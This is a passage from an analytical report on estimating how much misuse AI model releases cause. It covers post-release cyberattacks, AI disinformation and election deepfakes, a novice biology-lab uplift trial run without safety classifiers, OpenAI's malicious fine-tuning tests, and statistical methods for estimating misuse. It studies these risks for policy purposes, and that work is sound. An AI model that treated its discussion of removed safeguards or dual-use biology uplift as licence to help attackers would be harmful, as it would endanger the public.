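| NCSC: marked rise since September | From days 4–33 onward | Day 88 |
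| FBI: campaigns since at least October | From days 34–64 or earlier | Day 99 |

The increase that the NCSC later dated to September had apparently begun by day 39, when Lambert saw little evidence of harm. The agency did not announce it until day 88. A month or two without public reports of harm is therefore weak evidence that a release was harmless, and anyone who wants to judge a model by its consequences should wait at least a full quarter.

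The rise started within five weeks of the release, which also suggests that established attackers were responsible. A group that already runs a framework can try a new model on the day it appears. Newcomers have to hear about the model, find a framework, get both working and choose a victim, and most people take longer than five weeks to act on a new idea. If there is a large latent pool of beginners, much of its effect may come in 2027.

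The short gap is just as consistent with a cause that predates GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 had been available since 16 June, 11 weeks before September began. Perhaps it was too weak to matter, and the better GLM-5.3 caused the rise. Or perhaps attackers need about 11 weeks to put a new open model to use, in which case GLM-5.2 caused the September rise and the effect of GLM-5.3 would not have started until mid-November. The spread of Artex and its rivals could also explain the timing without either model.

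The dates alone are not enough to tell which of these accounts is right, but evidence from the attackers' equipment might be. Investigators who seize a server that ran a framework may find which model it was using and since when. If most of the September attacks relied on DeepSeek or on resold access to closed models, GLM-5.3 added little to them. A steady shift towards GLM-5.3 after August would show that attackers preferred it. Investigators could conclude that it made attacks possible only if they found some that had been attempted with older models and failed.

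## When other barriers remain: disinformation and biological weapons

Cyberattacks seem to have increased in autumn 2026 because AI agents took over work that had needed skilled people. AI can also write a false news story in seconds and explain laboratory methods to anyone who asks, but there is little sign so far that it has made propaganda much more effective or biological attacks more common. A likely reason is that other barriers matter more than writing or information. A propagandist still has to find people who will read the story and believe it, and someone who wants to start an epidemic needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

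AI helps propagandists little by making lies easier to write, because writing them was already easy. But learning how to make a biological weapon was hard, and AI may be removing that barrier while others remain. Suppose that one would-be attacker in a hundred can acquire the knowledge and that none can do the laboratory work. If AI gives the knowledge to half of all would-be attackers, there are still no weapons. But if something later lets one in ten do the laboratory work, one in 20 could succeed, compared with one in 1,000 without AI's help. An AI release with no visible effect can therefore make a later change more dangerous.

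### The cost of an audience

In early 2023 Meta offered researchers access to a language model called LLaMA, and about a week later someone leaked it. Many experts expected a surge in scams and disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, were sceptical because slightly weaker open models had been available for years and they knew of no documented malicious use of them outside a research study. Students, however, were cheating on homework with language models, and bot-written stories had swamped a science fiction magazine. Those cases suggest that when effort is the barrier, people take up a new tool quickly and others notice.

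Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations, organised attempts to sway public opinion. They thought spam might be similar, because a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. They cite a paper arguing that spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply.

They also proposed using the leak as a test, saying that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. A few months may be too short, since the rise in cyberattacks became public almost three months after the release of GLM-5.3. A propagandist also has more reason to stay hidden than a ransomware gang, which has to contact its victims.

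Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, extended the argument to readers. They wrote that demand limits misinformation, meaning the audience's appetite for it rather than the propagandist's wish to spread it. On their account, additional false stories spread further only if such stories are scarce or if people want more than they can find, and they saw no evidence of either. False stories are plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Their readers are mostly a small, very active group who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions.

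Better-written lies would not change much either, in their view, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the lies. AI can also improve reliable news. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, making the reliable ones 2 per cent more appealing adds one article to their reading. Misleading articles would have to become twice as appealing to add one. Simon and his co-authors estimate that the gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misleading articles than for reliable ones to have the same effect. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

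A hypothetical campaign with $100,000 to spend illustrates the difference between producing propaganda and persuading people. In this example, showing an advertisement a thousand times would cost $20, and one view in a thousand would change somebody's mind.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the advertisements | $5,000 | Almost nothing |
| Money left to show them | $95,000 | $100,000 |
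| Views | 4.75 million | 5 million |
| People persuaded | 4,750 | 5,000 |

The campaign might make a thousand different advertisements instead of ten, a hundredfold increase, but it would persuade only 5 per cent more people.

The saving is larger for an operation that pays staff to write posts from fake accounts, because labour is most of its budget. Hughes and his co-authors similarly found that AI made more difference to social media bots and spam websites than to hacking by beginners. Cheap production can therefore matter to some propagandists, but their posts still compete for the same limited attention.

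### Fakes in the elections of 2024

The 2024 elections were a better test than the months after the LLaMA leak, because AI tools were cheap and familiar by then. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case that the magazine WIRED had collected of people using AI to make political content for that year's elections worldwide. Half of the cases involved no deception, according to Schneier's summary of the study in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*.

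For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of hiring a video editor, voice actor or Photoshop expert instead of using AI. Reason reports that no estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. One supposed deepfake in the collection featured a hired human actor.

The estimate is convincing for single fakes but less informative about large numbers of them. At $300 each, 10,000 different videos would cost $3 million without AI. The collection also contains only known cases, so it would exclude any fake that nobody recognised.

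The most famous fake of 2024 was a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice, sent to voters in January. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because it was not repeated. A $1 production cost cannot have deterred imitators, but they may have feared prosecution or doubted that such a call would win any votes.

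*Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports the first explanation. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because this reduces their legal and reputational risks. Social context then affects whether the material resonates and how far it spreads. The paper presents this account as a rival to explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including those of Simon and of Kapoor and Narayanan. On this account, the binding barrier in the misuse formula is expected punishment. That barrier could fall without any new model if parties and voters stopped penalising candidates who use fakes.

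Two of the main false stories late in the American campaign also owed little to AI. One claimed that immigrants were eating people's pets, and the other concerned the government's response to two hurricanes. Schneier, a security researcher, argues that people share political material as social signalling. Someone who shares a story to show which side they are on doesn't need a realistic video. But PolitiFact also quotes a researcher, Schiff, who thinks deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, a harm that wouldn't show up in a study that measured only false beliefs.

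### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

By one count, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Nieman Lab (2026) credits the figure to Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*. The 2024 total would therefore have been about $60,000 at most.

That increase does not measure misuse, because it includes advertisements that used AI only in place of stock footage as well as deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Much of the spending was probably also diverted demand, since campaigns would have bought advertising anyway. The money also went on promotion, which Simon and his co-authors expected to stay expensive.

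About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. Both parties could use the same tools, so access cannot explain the difference. More likely, the two parties expected different reactions from their supporters and the press, which favours the account in *Generative Propaganda*. That account fits less well with the finding in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) that more than 70 per cent of 220 videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose its use. Some of the unlabelled videos may still have been obvious fakes.

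None of these figures measures how many voters changed their minds. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to see either an AI-made advertisement or a conventional one, then compare the two groups' opinions or votes.

### What AI can do to opinions

Most experiments of this kind have been done outside real campaigns. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) compiles several. The effects below are percentage-point changes in agreement or belief.

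| Material | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Written arguments about policy | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Conversations about trivia | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Conversations about policy | 76,977 | 12 | Not measured |

AI-written text persuaded people about as well as human-written text, so it could replace a propagandist's writers without making the propaganda much more persuasive. AI may make more of a difference to conversation, where the barrier was labour. A human canvasser can talk to only a few people at a time, and software removes that limit. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested in 2023 that personalised conversation was probably a bigger threat than cheaply produced text.

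A propagandist still has to get voters to start such a conversation, and outside the laboratory they also hear from the other side. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigating influence operations on their services found little evidence that people shared the material widely. Only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, although convincing fakes may not be flagged as misleading or recognised as AI-generated.

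The evidence therefore supports a small average effect, but a small effect can still do harm in a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The 250 extra people in the hypothetical campaign could come close to deciding a race like that.

### A short record of biological attacks

Very few groups or individuals outside governments have tried to use biological weapons, and their attempts mostly failed or caused limited harm. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep opponents from voting in a local election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died.

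Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far greater ambitions. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money and members with scientific training, and it attempted several biological attacks. None is known to have killed anyone, because the cult never managed to produce and spread an effective agent. It turned to nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

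The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research group at the US military academy at West Point, writes that the attack greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet.

Aum's failure suggests that motive, money and a general scientific education were not enough. The FBI's suspect already had specialist experience and access to the material. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and there may have been failed attempts that nobody discovered, but the known cases suggest that practical ability was a real barrier. To change the outcome, an AI model would have to supply some of that ability.

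### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of whether AI can do this. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on harmless tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and the other 77 to use it along with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

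| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial's results make a large average benefit unlikely for these models and participants, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

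The trial had less power to detect a benefit than its designers had planned, because so few people finished. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI, with a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

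Active Site also gave the participants advantages that few attackers would have: an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and separate, partly simplified tasks. About 94 per cent still failed to complete the core tasks. A lack of practical skill held most novices back even without the material barriers.

For one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested the correct materials about as often as the other group. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching somebody work can teach things that written instructions do not.

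In tests on a computer, by contrast, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial points out, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A model can evidently give the right answer without enabling a beginner to carry it out.

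These findings apply to the models of mid-2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can do more of the planning, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They also tested only novices, so the trial doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills.

Before the results were known, experts and practised forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. They were too optimistic about both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also asked what a future trial would imply if it found that AI made novices five times as successful. Forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One way to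 arrive at that ratio is to suppose that a quarter of the present risk comes from people whom AI would help. That quarter would grow fivefold while the rest stayed the same, and

0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

### OpenAI's worst case and a moving baseline

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to consider how other people could modify it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tested this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk, though it was perhaps marginally better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision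 to publish the weights.

The method remains useful, but the finding is out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI soon began treating two newer closed models, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, as High in capability as a precaution. If open models trail closed ones by about as many months in biology as in hacking, they probably passed o3 well before the end of 2026.

Comparing each new model with existing open models can also hide gradual increases in capability, because the baseline rises with every release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model's contribution to biological weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", which may be correct. But if each of eight successive models increased what a novice can do by 10 per cent over the last one, every developer could reasonably call its own contribution small, even though together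 the eight would more than double the novice's ability. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals, would reveal the accumulated change.

Specialised software also adds to the baseline. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

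Bengio and colleagues report that, according to some experts, novices still face significant challenges in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Researchers find it hard to measure how much these barriers protect people, because a realistic test could be dangerous or illegal. They have to use harmless substitutes, like the tasks in the Active Site trial.

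### Two explanations for the absence of attacks

Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI. One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to. Many thousands of people have the relevant training, and almost none of them have used it to attack anyone. Groups that want to kill can also use other weapons. A Combating Terrorism Center article on generative AI argues that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, accessible and reliable technologies, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. A gun is more reliable than an experimental biological weapon, and it can't start an epidemic that might reach the attacker's own family. If this explanation is right, N in the misuse formula is tiny, and better access adds very few attackers.

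The alternative is that a lack of ability has prevented attacks, and that this is now changing. Aum Shinrikyo wanted a biological weapon and could pay for one, but it couldn't make one that worked. On this view, the fact that skilled people never attacked is poor evidence of what unskilled people would do if they gained the ability. Some terrorists are also willing to adopt AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations.

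Boko Haram's use of AI is compatible with both explanations. It shows that such groups will learn a new tool but may prefer to use it for the kind of fighting they already know. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as biological, chemical and nuclear ones. If terrorists stay with familiar weapons, most of the harm from their use of AI would come from conventional attacks.

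The lack of past attacks does not show whether wider access would lead to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Most of the record dates from a time when few people could have made a biological weapon, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if many more could. Even a decade without an attack would put only a loose upper limit on the yearly rate.

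Unsuccessful attempts would be more informative. If lack of ability is the main barrier and AI is lowering it, more people should attempt to make a weapon, they should get further before failing, and police should discover more attempts. If hardly anyone wants such a weapon, arrests and suspicious orders should stay rare as models improve. The signs would be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with the five working scientists whose research could have supported weapons. Better surveillance could also increase the number of plots that police discover.

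### Predictions about a first attack

In October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They try to describe the first major attack before it happens so that its causes are easier to prevent. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

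In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He predicted that such an event would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

That prediction would fail if attackers used a closed model with strong safeguards. But it may be hard to check, because people will be inclined to call any safeguards poor after an attack has got past them. An attacker who ran an open model privately might also leave no evidence of having used AI. Because damage alone can qualify, the first major event could be a cyberattack that killed nobody, which would provide almost no evidence about whether people who want biological weapons can now make them.

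### Harm that yearly counts do not show

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) assesses how wars that do not involve the great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism. Much like the misuse formula, it splits expected harm into attempts, success rate and severity. It concludes that more such wars would probably increase the expected harm, partly because AI capabilities would spread. It expresses more confidence in a rise in the success rate than in a rise in attempts or severity, and describes the biological estimates as especially uncertain. Because the three factors multiply, a 30 per cent rise in each would more than double the expected harm.

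Suppose that releasing an open model causes 20,000 additional frauds a year, each costing its victim $1,000. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and that the epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage.

| | Additional frauds | Additional risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of no event in ten years | Practically none | 98%, compared with 99% before |

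The frauds would appear in police statistics within months. The added risk of an epidemic would almost certainly not show up in ten years of records, although its expected harm is 50 times as large. A regulator who judged the release by recorded incidents would therefore count only the frauds.

The larger figure depends on a probability that nobody has measured. In this example, the two expected costs are equal if the release raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by one in 50,000. If the increase is smaller, the frauds have the higher expected cost. No laboratory trial or attack record can distinguish an increase that small from no increase at all, so the comparison rests on judgements about how many people would attempt an attack and which barriers would still stop them.

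## Estimating how much misuse a release produces

The misuse that a release produces is the difference between the number of harmful acts people carry out after it and the number they would have carried out without it:

ΔM = M(with the release) − M(without the release)

Nobody can observe M(without the release), so an analyst has to decide what "without" means and then estimate it. If Z.ai had kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private, another company might have published a comparable model three months later. Compared with that outcome, the release accounts for about three months of additional attacks, but it accounts for every attack the model makes possible if the alternative is that nobody ever publishes such a model.

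An estimate of how much misuse one release produced is a poor guide to the next, which may reduce access friction by more or less. Predicting misuse requires the elasticity of harmful acts with respect to access friction, which should be negative because people do more of something when it gets easier.

### The data an estimate needs

| What the analyst needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| Date on which people gained access | Public for official releases, less clear for leaks and altered copies |
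| Fall in the total cost of the act | Testers measure fees and working time, but nobody has priced the fear of arrest |
| Harmful acts before and after | Partial counts from police, regulators, hotlines and companies |
| Share of acts that somebody notices | Missing for most crimes |
| Tool the offender used | Usually missing, especially if the model ran on a private computer |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Mostly missing, apart from requests that hosted models refused |
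| Number of offenders | Missing, because one person can look like many and many like one |

Attackers publish very little about their costs or organisation, and what they do reveal mostly concerns attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues had to build a model of cyberattacks from such material, and found widely different values for the same statistic in different sources.

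Researchers know more about what AI systems can do than about what people do with them. Goldstein and Sastry divide the evidence into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. To test plausibility, experts act as an offender and try to get a system to do a harmful task once. If they fail, a better prompt, an extra tool or some fine-tuning might still bring out the ability, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin by counting a near miss as plausible.

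Performance tests measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task compared with other methods. Kreps and Kriner, for example, sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators to see whether someone could use AI to fake constituents' opinions. The legislators answered AI-written letters only a few per cent less often than human-written ones.

Observed use covers who misuses a system, for what purpose and how often. The evidence comes from company monitoring, journalists and other investigators, and incident databases. It can contradict what experts expected. In the 1980s, American analysts worried that the Soviet Union would break into American networks if encryption code became public. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities.

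Tests of plausibility and performance help estimate the cost C and the chance of success p in the misuse formula. Only observed use shows how many people act and how often. Even a complete record of that use would not equal ΔM, because it would include diverted demand.

### Before and after a release date

The simplest way to estimate ΔM is to follow a count over time and look for a break at the release date. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits one straight line to the counts before the release and another to the counts after it:

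Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since release

Y is the count in a given week, and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₁ is the original trend, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The analyst extends the original trend to estimate what would have happened without the release. This assumes that the original trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the count at about the same time.

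*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) applied this method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used data from the public websites AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses that have attacked them, and Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

| | Malicious addresses reported per week | Cryptocurrency scams reported per week |
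|---|---|---|
| Fitted level just before the release | About 4.6 million | About 950 |
| Jump at the release | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| 95 per cent range for the jump | 0.63–1.61 million | 416–1,028 |
| Later change in the weekly trend | −16,670, possibly chance | +10 |

Luu and Samuel had no comparison series and advise caution about the cause. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks before the release, which could have increased both scams and reports of them. When Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and for the link between one week's count and the next, the estimated jump in scams stayed at about 700, but the range widened to 58 to 1,342.

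The scam website was also new. Luu and Samuel's data begin in January 2021, but TRM Labs, which runs the site, announced its launch on 18 May 2022 (*TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse*, 2022). The "before" period therefore combines 16 months before the launch with the site's first six months. If reports were rising because more people had heard of the site, a straight line fitted to the whole period would be too low by November, and the method would count the difference as an effect of ChatGPT.

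A few large campaigns could also have produced the jump in malicious addresses, because one attacker can use thousands of hijacked computers, each with its own address. The jump is surprisingly large given that, according to Hughes and colleagues, ChatGPT had given beginners little help with crime even three years after its release. Their forum data cannot show whether misuse rose after the release, because they removed the threads from before it, leaving no earlier period for comparison.

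### Anticipation, delay and changed reporting

People may react to a release before it happens. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights, and a careful company could have used that time to repair its systems. An attacker who expected such repairs had a reason to attack before they were made. Comparing attacks before and after the release would then understate its harm, because early repairs reduce the number of attacks after it and early attacks raise the number before it.

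Others react late. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) examines a legitimate use, what language-model researchers published on the code-sharing site GitHub around the release of Meta's LLaMA. Their activity fell in the week of the release, probably because they were trying out the new model, but later rose by an estimated 40 to 140 per cent, depending on the period and the method. An analyst who looked only at the first week would have concluded that LLaMA reduced research.

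The longer an analyst tracks misuse after a release, the more other events could explain a change. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, within weeks of LLaMA, and the study concludes that its data and design do not support strong claims about cause. The problem is worse in 2026 because capable open models have appeared every few months. The weeks after GLM-5.2 are also the weeks before GLM-5.3, so an analyst can't isolate each model's effect over a long period.

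Changes in reporting can distort a count even more. NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, received 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of these contained information that investigators could act on. The 22-fold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much abuse grew.

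Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, explains that Amazon had scanned its AI training data and found copies of known images of real victims. The reports did not concern new images made with AI. The head of NCMEC's tip line calls the volume "an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Just over 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made material, and just over 30,000 concerned users who had tried to generate it.

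An invented example shows how a change in detection affects an elasticity. A release halves the cost of a certain attack, from $2,000 to $1,000, and reports rise from 100 a month to 240. For changes this large, economists usually compare logarithms:

elasticity = ln(240 / 100) / ln(1,000 / 2,000) = 0.875 / −0.693 = −1.26

On this estimate, each 1 per cent fall in cost increases attacks by about 1.26 per cent. But if defenders noticed a quarter of all attacks before the release and half afterwards, the 100 reports represent 400 attacks and the 240 reports represent 480. Attacks would then have risen by 20 per cent instead of 140, and the elasticity would be −0.26.

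| Share of attacks noticed after the release | Attacks after the release (400 before) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no change) | 960 | −1.26 |
| 37.5% | 640 | −0.68 |
| 50% | 480 | −0.26 |
| 75% | 320 | +0.32 |

In the last row, attacks fell while reports more than doubled. All the rows are consistent with the same 240 reports, so the elasticity means little unless the analyst knows how detection changed.

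Two separate lists of attacks can be used to estimate the total, including attacks on neither list. Suppose an insurer knows of 100 attacks, a regulator knows of 120, and 30 appear on both lists. The insurer has found a quarter of the regulator's cases. If it has also found a quarter of all the others, there were about 400 attacks in total. Repeating the calculation after the release would show whether detection had improved. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. But a firm that tells its insurer may also have to tell the regulator, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

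### Comparing crimes that AI helps with and crimes it does not

A comparison group can help account for changes in misuse that would have happened anyway. The analyst measures the change among people who gained access and subtracts the change among similar people who did not. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that misuse would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the release. Nobody can test that assumption directly, but it is more believable if the two groups had similar trends before the release.

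*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) includes such a check. Some communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, banned AI-written answers in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Before the bans, detection software found similar shares of AI-written answers in these communities and in those without a ban. Afterwards, the share was lower in the communities with a ban, though some AI-written answers still got through.

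A staggered launch can also provide a comparison group. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia during those weeks to estimate what would have happened in the other three countries without the tool.

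An open-weight release leaves no comparison group of people without access. Anyone can download the file on the same day, and people who never download it may still buy a service from someone who did. The analyst therefore has to compare kinds of crime, such as phishing, where AI can write the messages, and card skimming, where a thief has to attach a copying device to a cash machine.

This comparison overstates the release's effect if offenders switch from skimming to phishing. Suppose that without the release both crimes would have grown from 1,000 cases to 1,150. The release adds 100 new phishing cases and shifts another 50 from skimming to phishing, so phishing rises to 1,300 and skimming to 1,100. The analyst subtracts skimming's increase of 100 from phishing's increase of 300 and gets 200, twice the true effect, because each shifted case counts both as an extra phishing case and as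 a missing skimming case.

Cyberattacks may allow a closer comparison. Testers could take a list of known software flaws and record which ones a new model can exploit. If the model causes attacks, exploitation of those flaws should rise after the release, while exploitation of the others continues its earlier trend. Better detection would instead affect both groups. The main risk is that defenders use the same model to decide which flaws to fix first, which would hide part of the effect.

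### A substitute for old road plans

Duranton and Turner used old railway maps and highway plans as instruments to estimate how much traffic new roads produce. A comparable instrument for misuse would have to change people's access to a model without otherwise affecting their wish or ability to do harm.

A sudden national ban might help estimate how much misuse access produces. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, so the timing was probably unrelated to crime. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

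The estimate is imprecise because a developer published a new version on only about 2.4 per cent of days. Given the statistical error, the fall could be between about 10 and 90 per cent. The developers' total activity did not clearly change. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 per cent.

Both studies found signs that Italians were getting round the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and returned to normal when it ended. Use of the anonymity network Tor also increased.

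Such evasion weakens the instrument. To find the effect of access, the analyst divides the change in misuse by the change in access. If a ban cuts access by only 5 per cent and misuse falls by 1 per cent, the estimate is that removing access completely would cut misuse by 20 per cent. But if the margin of error on the 1 per cent is 2 points either way, the margin on the 20 per cent is 40 points, and the effect could be anything from a 20 per cent increase to a 60 per cent fall. The estimate would also describe only the people the ban stopped, and someone planning a fraud has more reason to get around it with a VPN than someone who wants help with an email.

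Long-standing bans are no better as a guide, because a ban doesn't necessarily mean low use. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reports that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited, possibly because many scientists there needed more help writing in English.

Online crime adds a difficulty that road researchers don't have. A ban changes access where offenders live, but police record most crimes where victims live. If Italian fraudsters lost access to a model, the fall in fraud might appear in German statistics. A ban on a hosted model also doesn't affect copies of open models.

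Differences in what a model can do may be more useful. If a new open model wrote fluent Hungarian but poor Finnish for some technical reason, fraud against Hungarians should rise more than fraud against Finns. This comparison fails if developers concentrate on the languages of large, rich markets, because fraudsters prefer those markets too. People who make sexual images of classmates usually live in the same town as their victims, so a country that suddenly removed nudify apps from its app stores could provide a better test.

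### Asking experts

When counts are inadequate, analysts can ask experts how much AI would change each part of an attack. The most detailed attempt is a December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues for the research group SaferAI. They took baseline figures for attacks without useful help from AI from incident data, case studies and expert reviews, then estimated how AI would change the four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage).

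The researchers linked these factors to AI's abilities using two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts to estimate each factor on the assumption that an AI system could solve a particular task and every easier one. Software then drew many random combinations of values from the experts' ranges to calculate the expected damage per year.

The table gives results for the best AI available in autumn 2025. It ranks attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the top units of the most capable states).

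| Level | Attack | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and business email fraud | Higher, with the largest increase |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a smaller firm | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
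| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure operator | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure operator | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. All nine results come from five expert personas simulated with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reason given in the simulated responses for the two decreases was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the decreases may be partly an artefact, because the responses also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The largest increase is also doubtful, because phishing depends on the ability to deceive people and neither set of tasks tests it.

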